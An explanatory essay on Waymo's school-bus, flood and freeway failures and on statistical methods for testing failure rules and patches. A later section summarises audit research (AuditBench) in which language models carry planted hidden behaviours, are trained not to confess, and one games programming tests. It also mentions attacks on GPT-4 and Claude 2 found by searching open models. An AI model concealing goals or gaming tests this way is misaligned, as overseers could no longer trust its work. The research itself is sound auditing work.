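Violations continued after Waymo had updated every car. On 1 December, a car passed an Austin bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January, the district's count of violations had risen to 24.

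The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, has described one of these later violations in detail. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of a street with two through-lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car was travelling east, in the lane nearest the middle. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the following happened:

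1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, travelling east.
5. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

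Nothing in this account suggests that the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus. The car was on the other side of the road and stayed there until the assistant answered. The patch would probably have made no difference, because it changes what the car does for a bus with active signals, and the assistant had just told the car that the signals were not active. A different patch might have helped, such as a check by a second person or an instruction to keep waiting whenever the software has low confidence in its reading of the signals.

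The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. But the account shows that a car running the repaired software could commit the same violation for a different reason. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, but this doesn't help predict what the next Waymo car will do.

By December, Waymo seems to have looked beyond the original cause. Early that month, the district lent it a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Waymo said it was collecting data on various light patterns and conditions. Such data would help the software recognise a bus's signals, whereas the cause in the recall report concerned what the car did after it had begun to yield.

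In this session Waymo had something like a generator, since it could present its cars with one stopped bus after another. But a parking lot lacks the traffic, multiple lanes and crossing students of a real stop. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, said Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations after the session.

### Most of the incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The agency was still investigating as of 20 November, and the query does not establish that the fix failed.

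The statement is hard to interpret without the number of incidents and the period they cover. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the filing, reports that the total is not public. Eight weeks passed between Waymo's first known event and the end of the software update. If NHTSA counted incidents from that event until it opened the query, the period after the update was about 50 weeks long. At a constant weekly rate, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the update, so a majority of 60% would mean that the rate had fallen by about three-quarters. But if the count ended on 20 January 2026, when Waymo's answers to the agency's questions were due, it covered only nine weeks after the update, and a majority would mean that the rate had hardly fallen or had risen.

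Austin's own figures show the opposite pattern. Nineteen of its violations happened before Waymo finished the update, and by early March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets in all, according to The Texas Tribune. NHTSA therefore probably counted many incidents that are not on the district's list, perhaps from other cities or from Waymo's own monitoring. NHTSA also used a broader definition than a traffic ticket would require. Its questions to Waymo covered any car that passes a bus preparing to load or unload passengers, even if the bus's stop arm has only begun to move.

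Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is good evidence of improvement in Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses and recorded about 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, and if the cameras operated as before, the district would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. The lack of citations is much weaker evidence in places without such cameras. Even the first event that Waymo attributed to the fault did not lead to a citation.

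Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that, when announcing the recall, Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. It made a similar argument after one of its cars struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The Waymo car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation. Neither comparison measures how often a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus.

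Koopman compares Waymo's violation rate in Austin with that of human drivers. Waymo had 24 violations with a local fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, and he estimates about one per 100 cars for human drivers. But robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road than private cars do. If each drove ten times as far as a private car, that alone would account for most of the difference.

He also quotes the district's finding that about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. A ticket changes one driver's behaviour, while a successful software fix should improve all of Waymo's cars because they run common software. For the same reason, it is more reasonable to generalise from a single violation by a robotaxi than from one by a human driver.

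### Restricting where and when the cars drive

The district did not need to know the cause to ask for a remedy. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district argued that the software updates were not working, because five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. This was weak evidence, since the last of the five occurred on 14 November and Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November. The violations from December onwards made the district's case much stronger.

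The demand amounts to a deliberately broad rule, "any driving during school-bus hours". The rule has very low precision because nearly all the trips it would stop are harmless, but it would probably cover most of the violations, whatever their causes. For instance, it would have kept the car off the road on the morning of 12 January. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined to suspend service during those hours.

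In engineering terms, the district was asking Waymo to shrink the cars' *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a self-driving system is meant to operate. Koopman suggests narrower restrictions, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops around the times when buses are due, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The second would have kept the car waiting on 12 January if the software had already recognized the vehicle as a school bus.

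Waymo did restrict its cars in 2026, after they drove into flood water and into closed freeway lanes. The table shows what the company did and what happened next.

| Problem | Restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | From 20 April, no driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads | A car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May, and Waymo paused service in five cities |
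| Closed freeway ramps in Phoenix, April | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved the response to closures | Seven cars drove into freeway construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May |
| Freeway construction zones, May | Limits on freeway driving from 19 May, eased from 25 June as Waymo installed new software | More cars entered closed lanes in October and November, and California banned Waymo from its freeways |
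| Closed freeway lanes, November | No freeway rides anywhere in the US | Waymo was still working on a fix on 20 November |

The flood restriction began the day an empty car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes a temporary remedy that used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. This remedy required Waymo to predict where water would be, rather than requiring the software to judge its depth. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that a car in Atlanta got stuck during storms a month later.

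The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *waymo atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that one passenger's taxi had trouble with water three times. It first got stuck in a flooded church parking lot, and about 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The recall report describes cars that slow down but do not stop on higher-speed roads. This does not cover the parking lot, which was not a higher-speed road, or the flooded road, where the car did not slow down. As with the buses, the recall described the defect more narrowly than the violation. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, which a weather-based restriction would miss.

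A ban on freeway driving has no such gap, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever the fault in its software. The difficulty comes when the company replaces the ban with a patch. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the incidents in May: the software failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The patch addressed both causes and also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to return its cars to the freeways on 25 June and had updated all of them by 29 June.

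Incidents resumed in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that in one of them, a car tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic on the freeway. A rule about construction zones would not cover a moving police roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then halted freeway rides throughout the US.

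On 19 November Waymo filed a recall for closed freeway lanes, a broader category than "construction zones". The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo also filed one for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. In May, a car had stopped as an officer directed, but then other traffic hid the officer from it, and it moved forward and hit another vehicle. Some of the school-bus violations look similar from outside, since those cars also stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. It might be useful to test the rule "moves off before it is allowed to" across all such situations, but the incidents could have unrelated causes.

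Waymo never published a reason for restricting its cars in these cases but not around school buses. One possible reason is that freeways are easy to remove from a map, and the company can still serve a city without them. But school buses run on ordinary streets all over the city, and the hours when the district wanted Waymo to stop operating include the morning and evening commutes.

### Who could see the logs

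The district's cameras record vehicles that fail to stop, so the district had a list of violations but no list of the times a Waymo car stopped and waited. Like the people who described groups of misclassified photographs, the district therefore could not tell which circumstances made a failure more likely.

Waymo has records of both outcomes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. The number of uneventful encounters needed to show that a fix works is a statistical question, but outsiders would first need to know how many of those buses had stopped with their signals on.

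NHTSA can demand much more than a school district can. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asked Waymo for:

- video of every incident, starting at least 30 seconds before the possible violation
- the paths the software had planned and its predictions of where other road users would go
- the software version in each car and every relevant change since March 2020
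- recordings of any help from remote assistants
- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus
- an explanation of the decisions that led to each possible violation

The planned paths and predictions would let the agency check Waymo's stated cause against individual violations. If a car drove on because of a faulty prediction, the recordings might show that the software predicted the bus would move. The request also asks how many stopped buses the cars encountered, which would let the agency calculate a violation rate. But it asks for video and predictions only for the incidents. Without similar recordings of uneventful encounters, the agency could not learn which conditions separate failures from correct stops.

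In its 12 numbered requests, NHTSA does not ask for a copy of the software that it could run itself, so it would still depend on Waymo for new tests. Waymo also writes the explanations of its software's decisions, although it faces fines if it fails to respond fully. Waymo can ask the agency to treat parts of its answers as confidential, in which case the public sees only a redacted version.

Only Waymo could test the stated cause directly, by replaying the recorded encounters in simulation with the prediction method from before 20 August. If a car still drove past the bus in the replay, that violation would need another explanation.

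## Checking what a rule covers from outside the model

A tester who can generate inputs gathers evidence much faster than a school district that can only wait for violations. The tester can check a rule's precision with a few hundred inputs, but checking its recall can take millions, because violations are usually rare and the ones the rule misses are rarer still.

### How many inputs a tester needs

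Suppose a tester generates 300 new inputs that match a rule, and every one causes a violation. If the rule's true precision is p, the probability of this result is p³⁰⁰. For p = 0.99, that is 0.049. A rule with precision below 99% would produce 300 violations in a row less than 5% of the time, so the tester can claim a precision of at least 99% with 95% confidence. In general, n violations in a row support a precision of at least about 1 − 3/n at the same confidence level, so 30 are enough for 90% and 3,000 for 99.9%.

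Few rules do so well. If only a share p of the matching inputs leads to violations, the 95% margin of error on the estimate is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The tester needs about 246 matching inputs to measure a precision of about 80% to within five percentage points (0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 246).

The same formula works for recall, except that n now counts violations. Suppose the system produces a violation on one input in 10,000, and 80% of violations match the rule. To estimate this share, the tester again needs a sample of 246, this time of violations. They have to come from random inputs, because other ways of collecting them might favour those that match. Finding 246 violations takes about 2.5 million inputs, and the oracle has to judge every input.

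It takes less work to discover that the rule misses anything at all. A fifth of the violations don't match the rule, so if the rule matches only a small share of all inputs, about one non-matching input in 50,000 leads to a violation. The probability of seeing none in m non-matching inputs is

(1 − 1/50,000)ᵐ

If missed violations occur at a rate of one in 50,000 inputs, a tester who checks about 150,000 inputs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the tester finds none, missed violations are probably rarer than that. Recall would then be above 80%, provided that the overall violation rate is one in 10,000.

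Both numbers grow as violations become rarer. The table again assumes a recall of 80%.

| Violation rate | Non-matching inputs needed to see one missed violation | Random inputs needed to estimate recall to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 15 million | 250 million |

All these figures are reliable only if the test inputs occur in the same proportions as in real use. A simulator or a language model can produce millions of inputs, but seldom in those proportions. The operator's records are usually the best source, but outsiders rarely have them.

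### Making recall cheaper to estimate

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes how to estimate the recall of a search over a large document collection from two random samples, one of the documents returned and one of the rest. A tester can do the same with matching and non-matching inputs. In our example, however, even if the tester already knew exactly how often matching violations occur, estimating recall to within five points would require finding about 39 missed violations, which would take about two million non-matching inputs.

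According to the paper, the resulting estimate is also biased, and the bias can be serious when samples are small and the items are very rare or very common. In our example, a tester who checks only 50,000 non-matching inputs has a 37% chance of finding no missed violations, and would then estimate the recall at 100%.

Recall is practical to measure where violations are common. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) examined an EU law that requires social media platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it found only 33% of the toxic comments (its recall), and only 58% of the comments it flagged were toxic (its precision). A filter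 that removed nothing would have been 94.1% accurate. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that platforms should report precision and recall.

Of the comments the filter left in place, 4.1% were toxic. By the usual formula, estimating this share to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,250 random comments. According to Wei and colleagues, an estimate this precise would put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

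They then reduced the labelling with *stratified sampling*. A classifier sorts the remaining comments into groups by how likely they are to be toxic. People label a random sample from each group, taking more from groups that mix toxic and harmless comments. The overall estimate weights each group's rate of toxic comments by the group's size. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved none. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because people still decide which comments are toxic.

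### Why a directed search does not give a failure rate

Stratified sampling tests some groups more heavily than others and then corrects for the imbalance. The searches that made a simulated truck crash or a language model answer wrongly also concentrated on likely failures, but they did not correct for this, so the share of their tests that fail depends on how good the search is as well as how good the system is.

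The correction is called *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in ordinary use and q(x) the probability that the search tries it. Each violation then counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x), and the estimated violation rate after n tests is

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all tests that led to a violation

Suppose that one traffic encounter in 10,000 is a close cut-in. A tester runs 1,000 simulations and makes half of them close cut-ins. Of these 500, 100 end in a collision, and none of the other 500 do. The raw collision rate is 10%, but the tester simulated close cut-ins 5,000 times as often as they occur in traffic, so each collision gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate is 100/5,000 collisions per 1,000 encounters, or one collision in 50,000 encounters.

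This method gives the right answer on average, but here the estimate could be far too low. Finding no collision in 500 ordinary encounters rules out only rates above about 3/500, or 0.6%. If one ordinary encounter in 1,000 ended in a collision, the tester would probably have seen none in 500, and the true rate would be about 50 times the estimate. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of encounters needed to measure a kind of failure that the tester already suspects, but not the number needed to find other kinds.

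The tester also has to know both probabilities. For simulated sensor noise, p(x) comes from the noise model. But a program that learns from its own results keeps changing what it tries, which makes q(x) hard to calculate. When a language model writes the test questions, p(x) is also unknown, because nobody knows how often real users would ask them. The tester then can't reliably convert the share of wrong answers into an error rate for ordinary use.

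### Good results by chance

Programs that learn rules may consider thousands of candidates and report the ones that fit best. Some will fit well by chance. Imagine 1,000 rules that have nothing to do with a system's failures. Each matches ten recorded inputs, and 10% of all inputs are violations. For any one of these rules, the probability that k of its ten inputs are violations is

C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ

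where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of ten. Adding this up for k from 5 to 10 gives about 0.0016. Among 1,000 worthless rules, one or two will therefore show five or more violations and appear to have a precision of at least 50%, five times the rate for inputs in general.

Ten fresh inputs that match such a rule will contain one violation on average, and the chance of five or more is again only 0.16%. The tester could instead require more violations in the original data. If a rule needed seven out of ten, the chance that any of the 1,000 worthless rules would pass falls to about 1%, but a genuine rule with a precision of 50% would pass only 17% of the time.

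The data are fresh only until someone uses them to choose a rule. If a tester checks a rule on new inputs and then revises it based on the results, those inputs are no longer fresh for checking the revised rule. The 500 new scenes for each of the object detector's rules were fresh because the researchers had already chosen the rules.

### Rival rules that fit every observed case

A tester can't use fresh data to tell two rules apart if every new case matches both or neither. The tester needs inputs that match only one of the rules.

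*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) presents ArticulateRules, a set of tasks that test whether a language model can follow a simple rule and then state it. The model sees short strings of words labeled "true" or "false" and has to label another string. One rule is that the string contains the word "cat" and a digit. The string "pig dog 4 cat lizard" is true under this rule, but it would also be true if the rule required only the word, only the digit, or either one. Changing one word at a time distinguishes these four possible rules.

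| String | Only "cat" matters | Only the digit matters | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pig dog 4 cat lizard | true | true | true | true |
| pig dog 4 gato lizard | false | true | false | true |
| pig dog red cat lizard | true | false | false | true |

Each rule predicts a different pair of answers for the two altered strings, so two tests are enough. A thousand more strings containing both "cat" and a digit would not have distinguished the rules.

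Changing one feature at a time can still mislead. If either the word or the digit is enough to produce the answer, removing only one doesn't change it, and a tester might conclude that both are irrelevant. Removing both at once would correct this. With ten features that are either present or absent, changing each one separately takes ten tests, but trying every combination takes 1,024. Language models also sometimes change their answer when the input hasn't changed, so each version needs several runs. Some features are also hard to change alone. In a simulated street, for example, making the time of day later also moves the shadows.

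A tester can check a rule about photographs by editing them. The Barlow method linked a network's errors on purses to a missing buckle, but it does not distinguish between two kinds of problem that Singla and colleagues describe. The network may rely on a *spurious correlation*, something that merely tends to appear with the object, such as food on a plate, or it may rely too heavily on an *overemphasised feature*, which is a real part of the object. They put the buckle in the second group and suggest masking buckles in the training images. Before doing that, a tester could paint out the buckle in photographs that the network classifies correctly. If the network still recognises the purses, something else about purses without buckles is probably causing the errors.

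Sherburn and colleagues altered strings in 15 ways, including misspelling words, translating them and moving them to a different position. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model, until it followed ten of their rules more than 90% of the time on both ordinary and altered strings. For each of the three most effective alterations, they then repeated the training without that alteration and tested the model on it. The model still followed all ten rules more than 90% of the time with inserted instructions, but only six with extra spaces and three with changes in text formatting. A rule that describes a model's behaviour under many kinds of change can therefore still fail under another.

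Even a perfect match would not prove that the model uses the rule. As Sherburn and colleagues point out, a model that appears to check whether a string contains "lizard" could be checking for "lizard" or "zyrpluk", a word they made up. Only a test that includes "zyrpluk" would reveal the difference. The simpler rule is just as good for predicting how the model will treat ordinary text, but it would be a poor guide to what an attacker could make the model do.

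Asking the model for its rule did not solve the problem either. The fine-tuned GPT-3 could not correctly state any of 200 rules it was following. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in 72% of cases for the three types of rule it followed best. Most of this work dates from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The main caution still applies, though, because a model may give a correct description only because it is the most likely answer given the examples, and not because it reflects how the model chose its labels.

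### Tests with planted failures

Recall is easy to measure when the tester already knows every failure, which researchers can arrange by planting the failures themselves. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SpotCheck, which plants failures in networks that classify simple pictures of coloured shapes.

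Each network learns to detect whether a picture contains a square. To plant a *blindspot*, SpotCheck gives the wrong label to every training picture with a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle. Plumb and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, each with one to three blindspots. The networks were right about 99% of the pictures outside their blindspots and wrong about nearly all of those inside.

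They then ran four slice discovery methods, each of which could return up to ten groups of pictures. A group counted as belonging to a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's pictures came from that blindspot. A method counted as finding a blindspot if the groups belonging to it together contained at least 80% of the blindspot's pictures.

Plumb and colleagues repeated the test with photographs, where a blindspot might be "elephants with people". They lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder. The results cover only the 65 out of 90 networks that learned all their planted blindspots.

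| Method | Blindspots found, shapes | Groups that belonged to no blindspot, shapes | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The methods rarely returned a group that belonged to no blindspot, but they missed many blindspots. On photographs, even the best method missed more than half. The methods found a smaller share of the blindspots when a network had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. Earlier tests mostly used networks with a single blindspot, so those tests probably made the methods look better than they were.

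These results are harder to apply to failures that nobody planted. In the photographs, a group that belongs to no planted blindspot might still be a natural one, so Plumb and colleagues could not calculate the share of false discoveries there. They also leave open whether planted blindspots differ from natural ones, but natural ones are probably less severe. The networks failed on nearly every picture in a planted blindspot, while the network that Barlow examined still recognised most purses without buckles. PlaneSpot did better than Domino on planted blindspots, but when people in a later study described groups of natural failures, their descriptions were correct more often for Domino's groups. The two studies measured different things, but a method that is good at finding planted failures may not be the best for natural ones.

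### The case for opening the model

Everything so far treats the system as a black box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is not enough for a serious audit. It says that, in general, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. The sample sizes in this section assume that future inputs will resemble the random ones. That assumption fails when an attacker looks for the one input that triggers a hidden fault.

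With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and use this to find failures that random testing would almost never find. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running this kind of search on an open model and reusing the result. An auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether harmful abilities return, or study a safety filter separately from the model it protects.

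A model's internals might also provide evidence that a failure will not occur. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box tests can look for this, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, the model could hardly adapt its answers to that information. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly enough to give strong assurances of this kind.

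Developers worry that such access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their tools on the developer's servers, or work on site as nuclear inspectors do. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box tests. These tests work the same way whatever is inside the system, and they show how the tested version behaves on the inputs the auditor tries. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more than these tests.

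### Rules about neurons need the same tests

Scores for rules based on internal activity can look impressive. Formica and colleagues used such rules, singly and in combinations of up to ten, to predict what an image shows. The table gives the rules' average scores on new images.

| Network | Precision, single rule | Precision, combined rules | Recall, single rule | Recall, combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
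| Handwritten digits | 99.7% | 98.8% | 59.6% | 85.3% |
| Lymphoma, first network | 99.6% | 98.9% | 53.9% | 84.7% |
| Lymphoma, second network | 99.6% | 98.2% | 88.8% | 98.7% |

These scores are far better than those of most failure rules learned from outside, but the rules that earned them predict something easier. A network that has learned to recognise digits will have neurons that respond differently to different digits, but its training doesn't require any neuron to respond differently when the network is about to make a mistake. In the study of the object detector, adding activations mostly made the failure rules worse.

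Such rules also need to be tested on new data. Every rule was 100% precise on the images used to learn it, because the method kept only decision-tree paths on which all the training images agreed. On new images, the combined rule for one type of lymphoma had a precision of 93.5%. In an earlier study that Formica and colleagues cite, rules of this kind had an average precision of 76.6% on a benchmark called TaxiNet, and at least one had a precision of zero. The lymphoma test may also have been too easy, because it included only image patches that an existing classifier had labelled with a confidence above 95%.

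The rules are also not necessarily easier to understand than the network. For handwritten digits, raising recall on the training images to 95% lengthened the average rule from about 20 conditions to about 780, each a threshold on a neuron's activity.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of access more directly in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in language models, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard, since a real auditor would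 still have to find out which one.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The three best results came from black-box tools, which don't use the model's internal activity. With the best of these, a second model wrote many openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format, and success rose to 58.0%. A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have.

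The result depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. The text-completion tool did best on models that had trained on documents, perhaps because it prompted the models to reproduce those documents. On the hardest models, which had trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. The best tools need no access to weights, but they need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows.

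Useful internal evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its internal activity showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In another case, features related to AI regulation did lead the agent to ask about that subject. It found the model's bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the internal features. Two of the black-box tools found it in 15 of 16.

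In these examples, internals helped when they suggested what to test next. Measuring the precision and recall of a rule that came from them still takes as many inputs as for any other rule. An auditor with full access could search for missed violations with less work by sorting inputs by their activations before sampling, as Wei and colleagues did with a classifier for comments, but the oracle would still have to judge each sampled input.

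### After a patch

A rule becomes obsolete once a patch based on it succeeds. If the patch stops every violation that matches the rule, the rule's precision falls to zero. Its recall also falls to zero if any other violations remain. Tests of the old system show that the rule was right before the patch, but the patched system needs its own tests.

The tester first has to find out whether the patch works on matching inputs. The calculation is the same as for precision, with passes in place of violations. After 300 passes in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that the remaining violation rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passes in a row. For a fix like Waymo's for school buses, that lower rate would require about 30,000 encounters with stopped buses that have their signals on, without a single violation. All the encounters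 should involve the same software version, or at least versions that treat buses the same way.

A patch can also cause violations elsewhere. Plumb and colleagues cite research in which repairing one blindspot of an image classifier often worsened its performance on others. Checking for this means testing inputs that don't match the rule, where new violations may be as rare as the ones the rule missed.

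If a system has few possible outputs, as an image classifier does, a developer who keeps the old version can avoid most of the labelling by running both versions on the same inputs. Where the outputs agree, the patch has neither added nor removed a violation, so the oracle has to judge only the inputs where they differ. If they differ on one input in 1,000, that is 2,500 cases out of 2.5 million. An outsider can make the same comparison only with inputs and outputs saved before the update.
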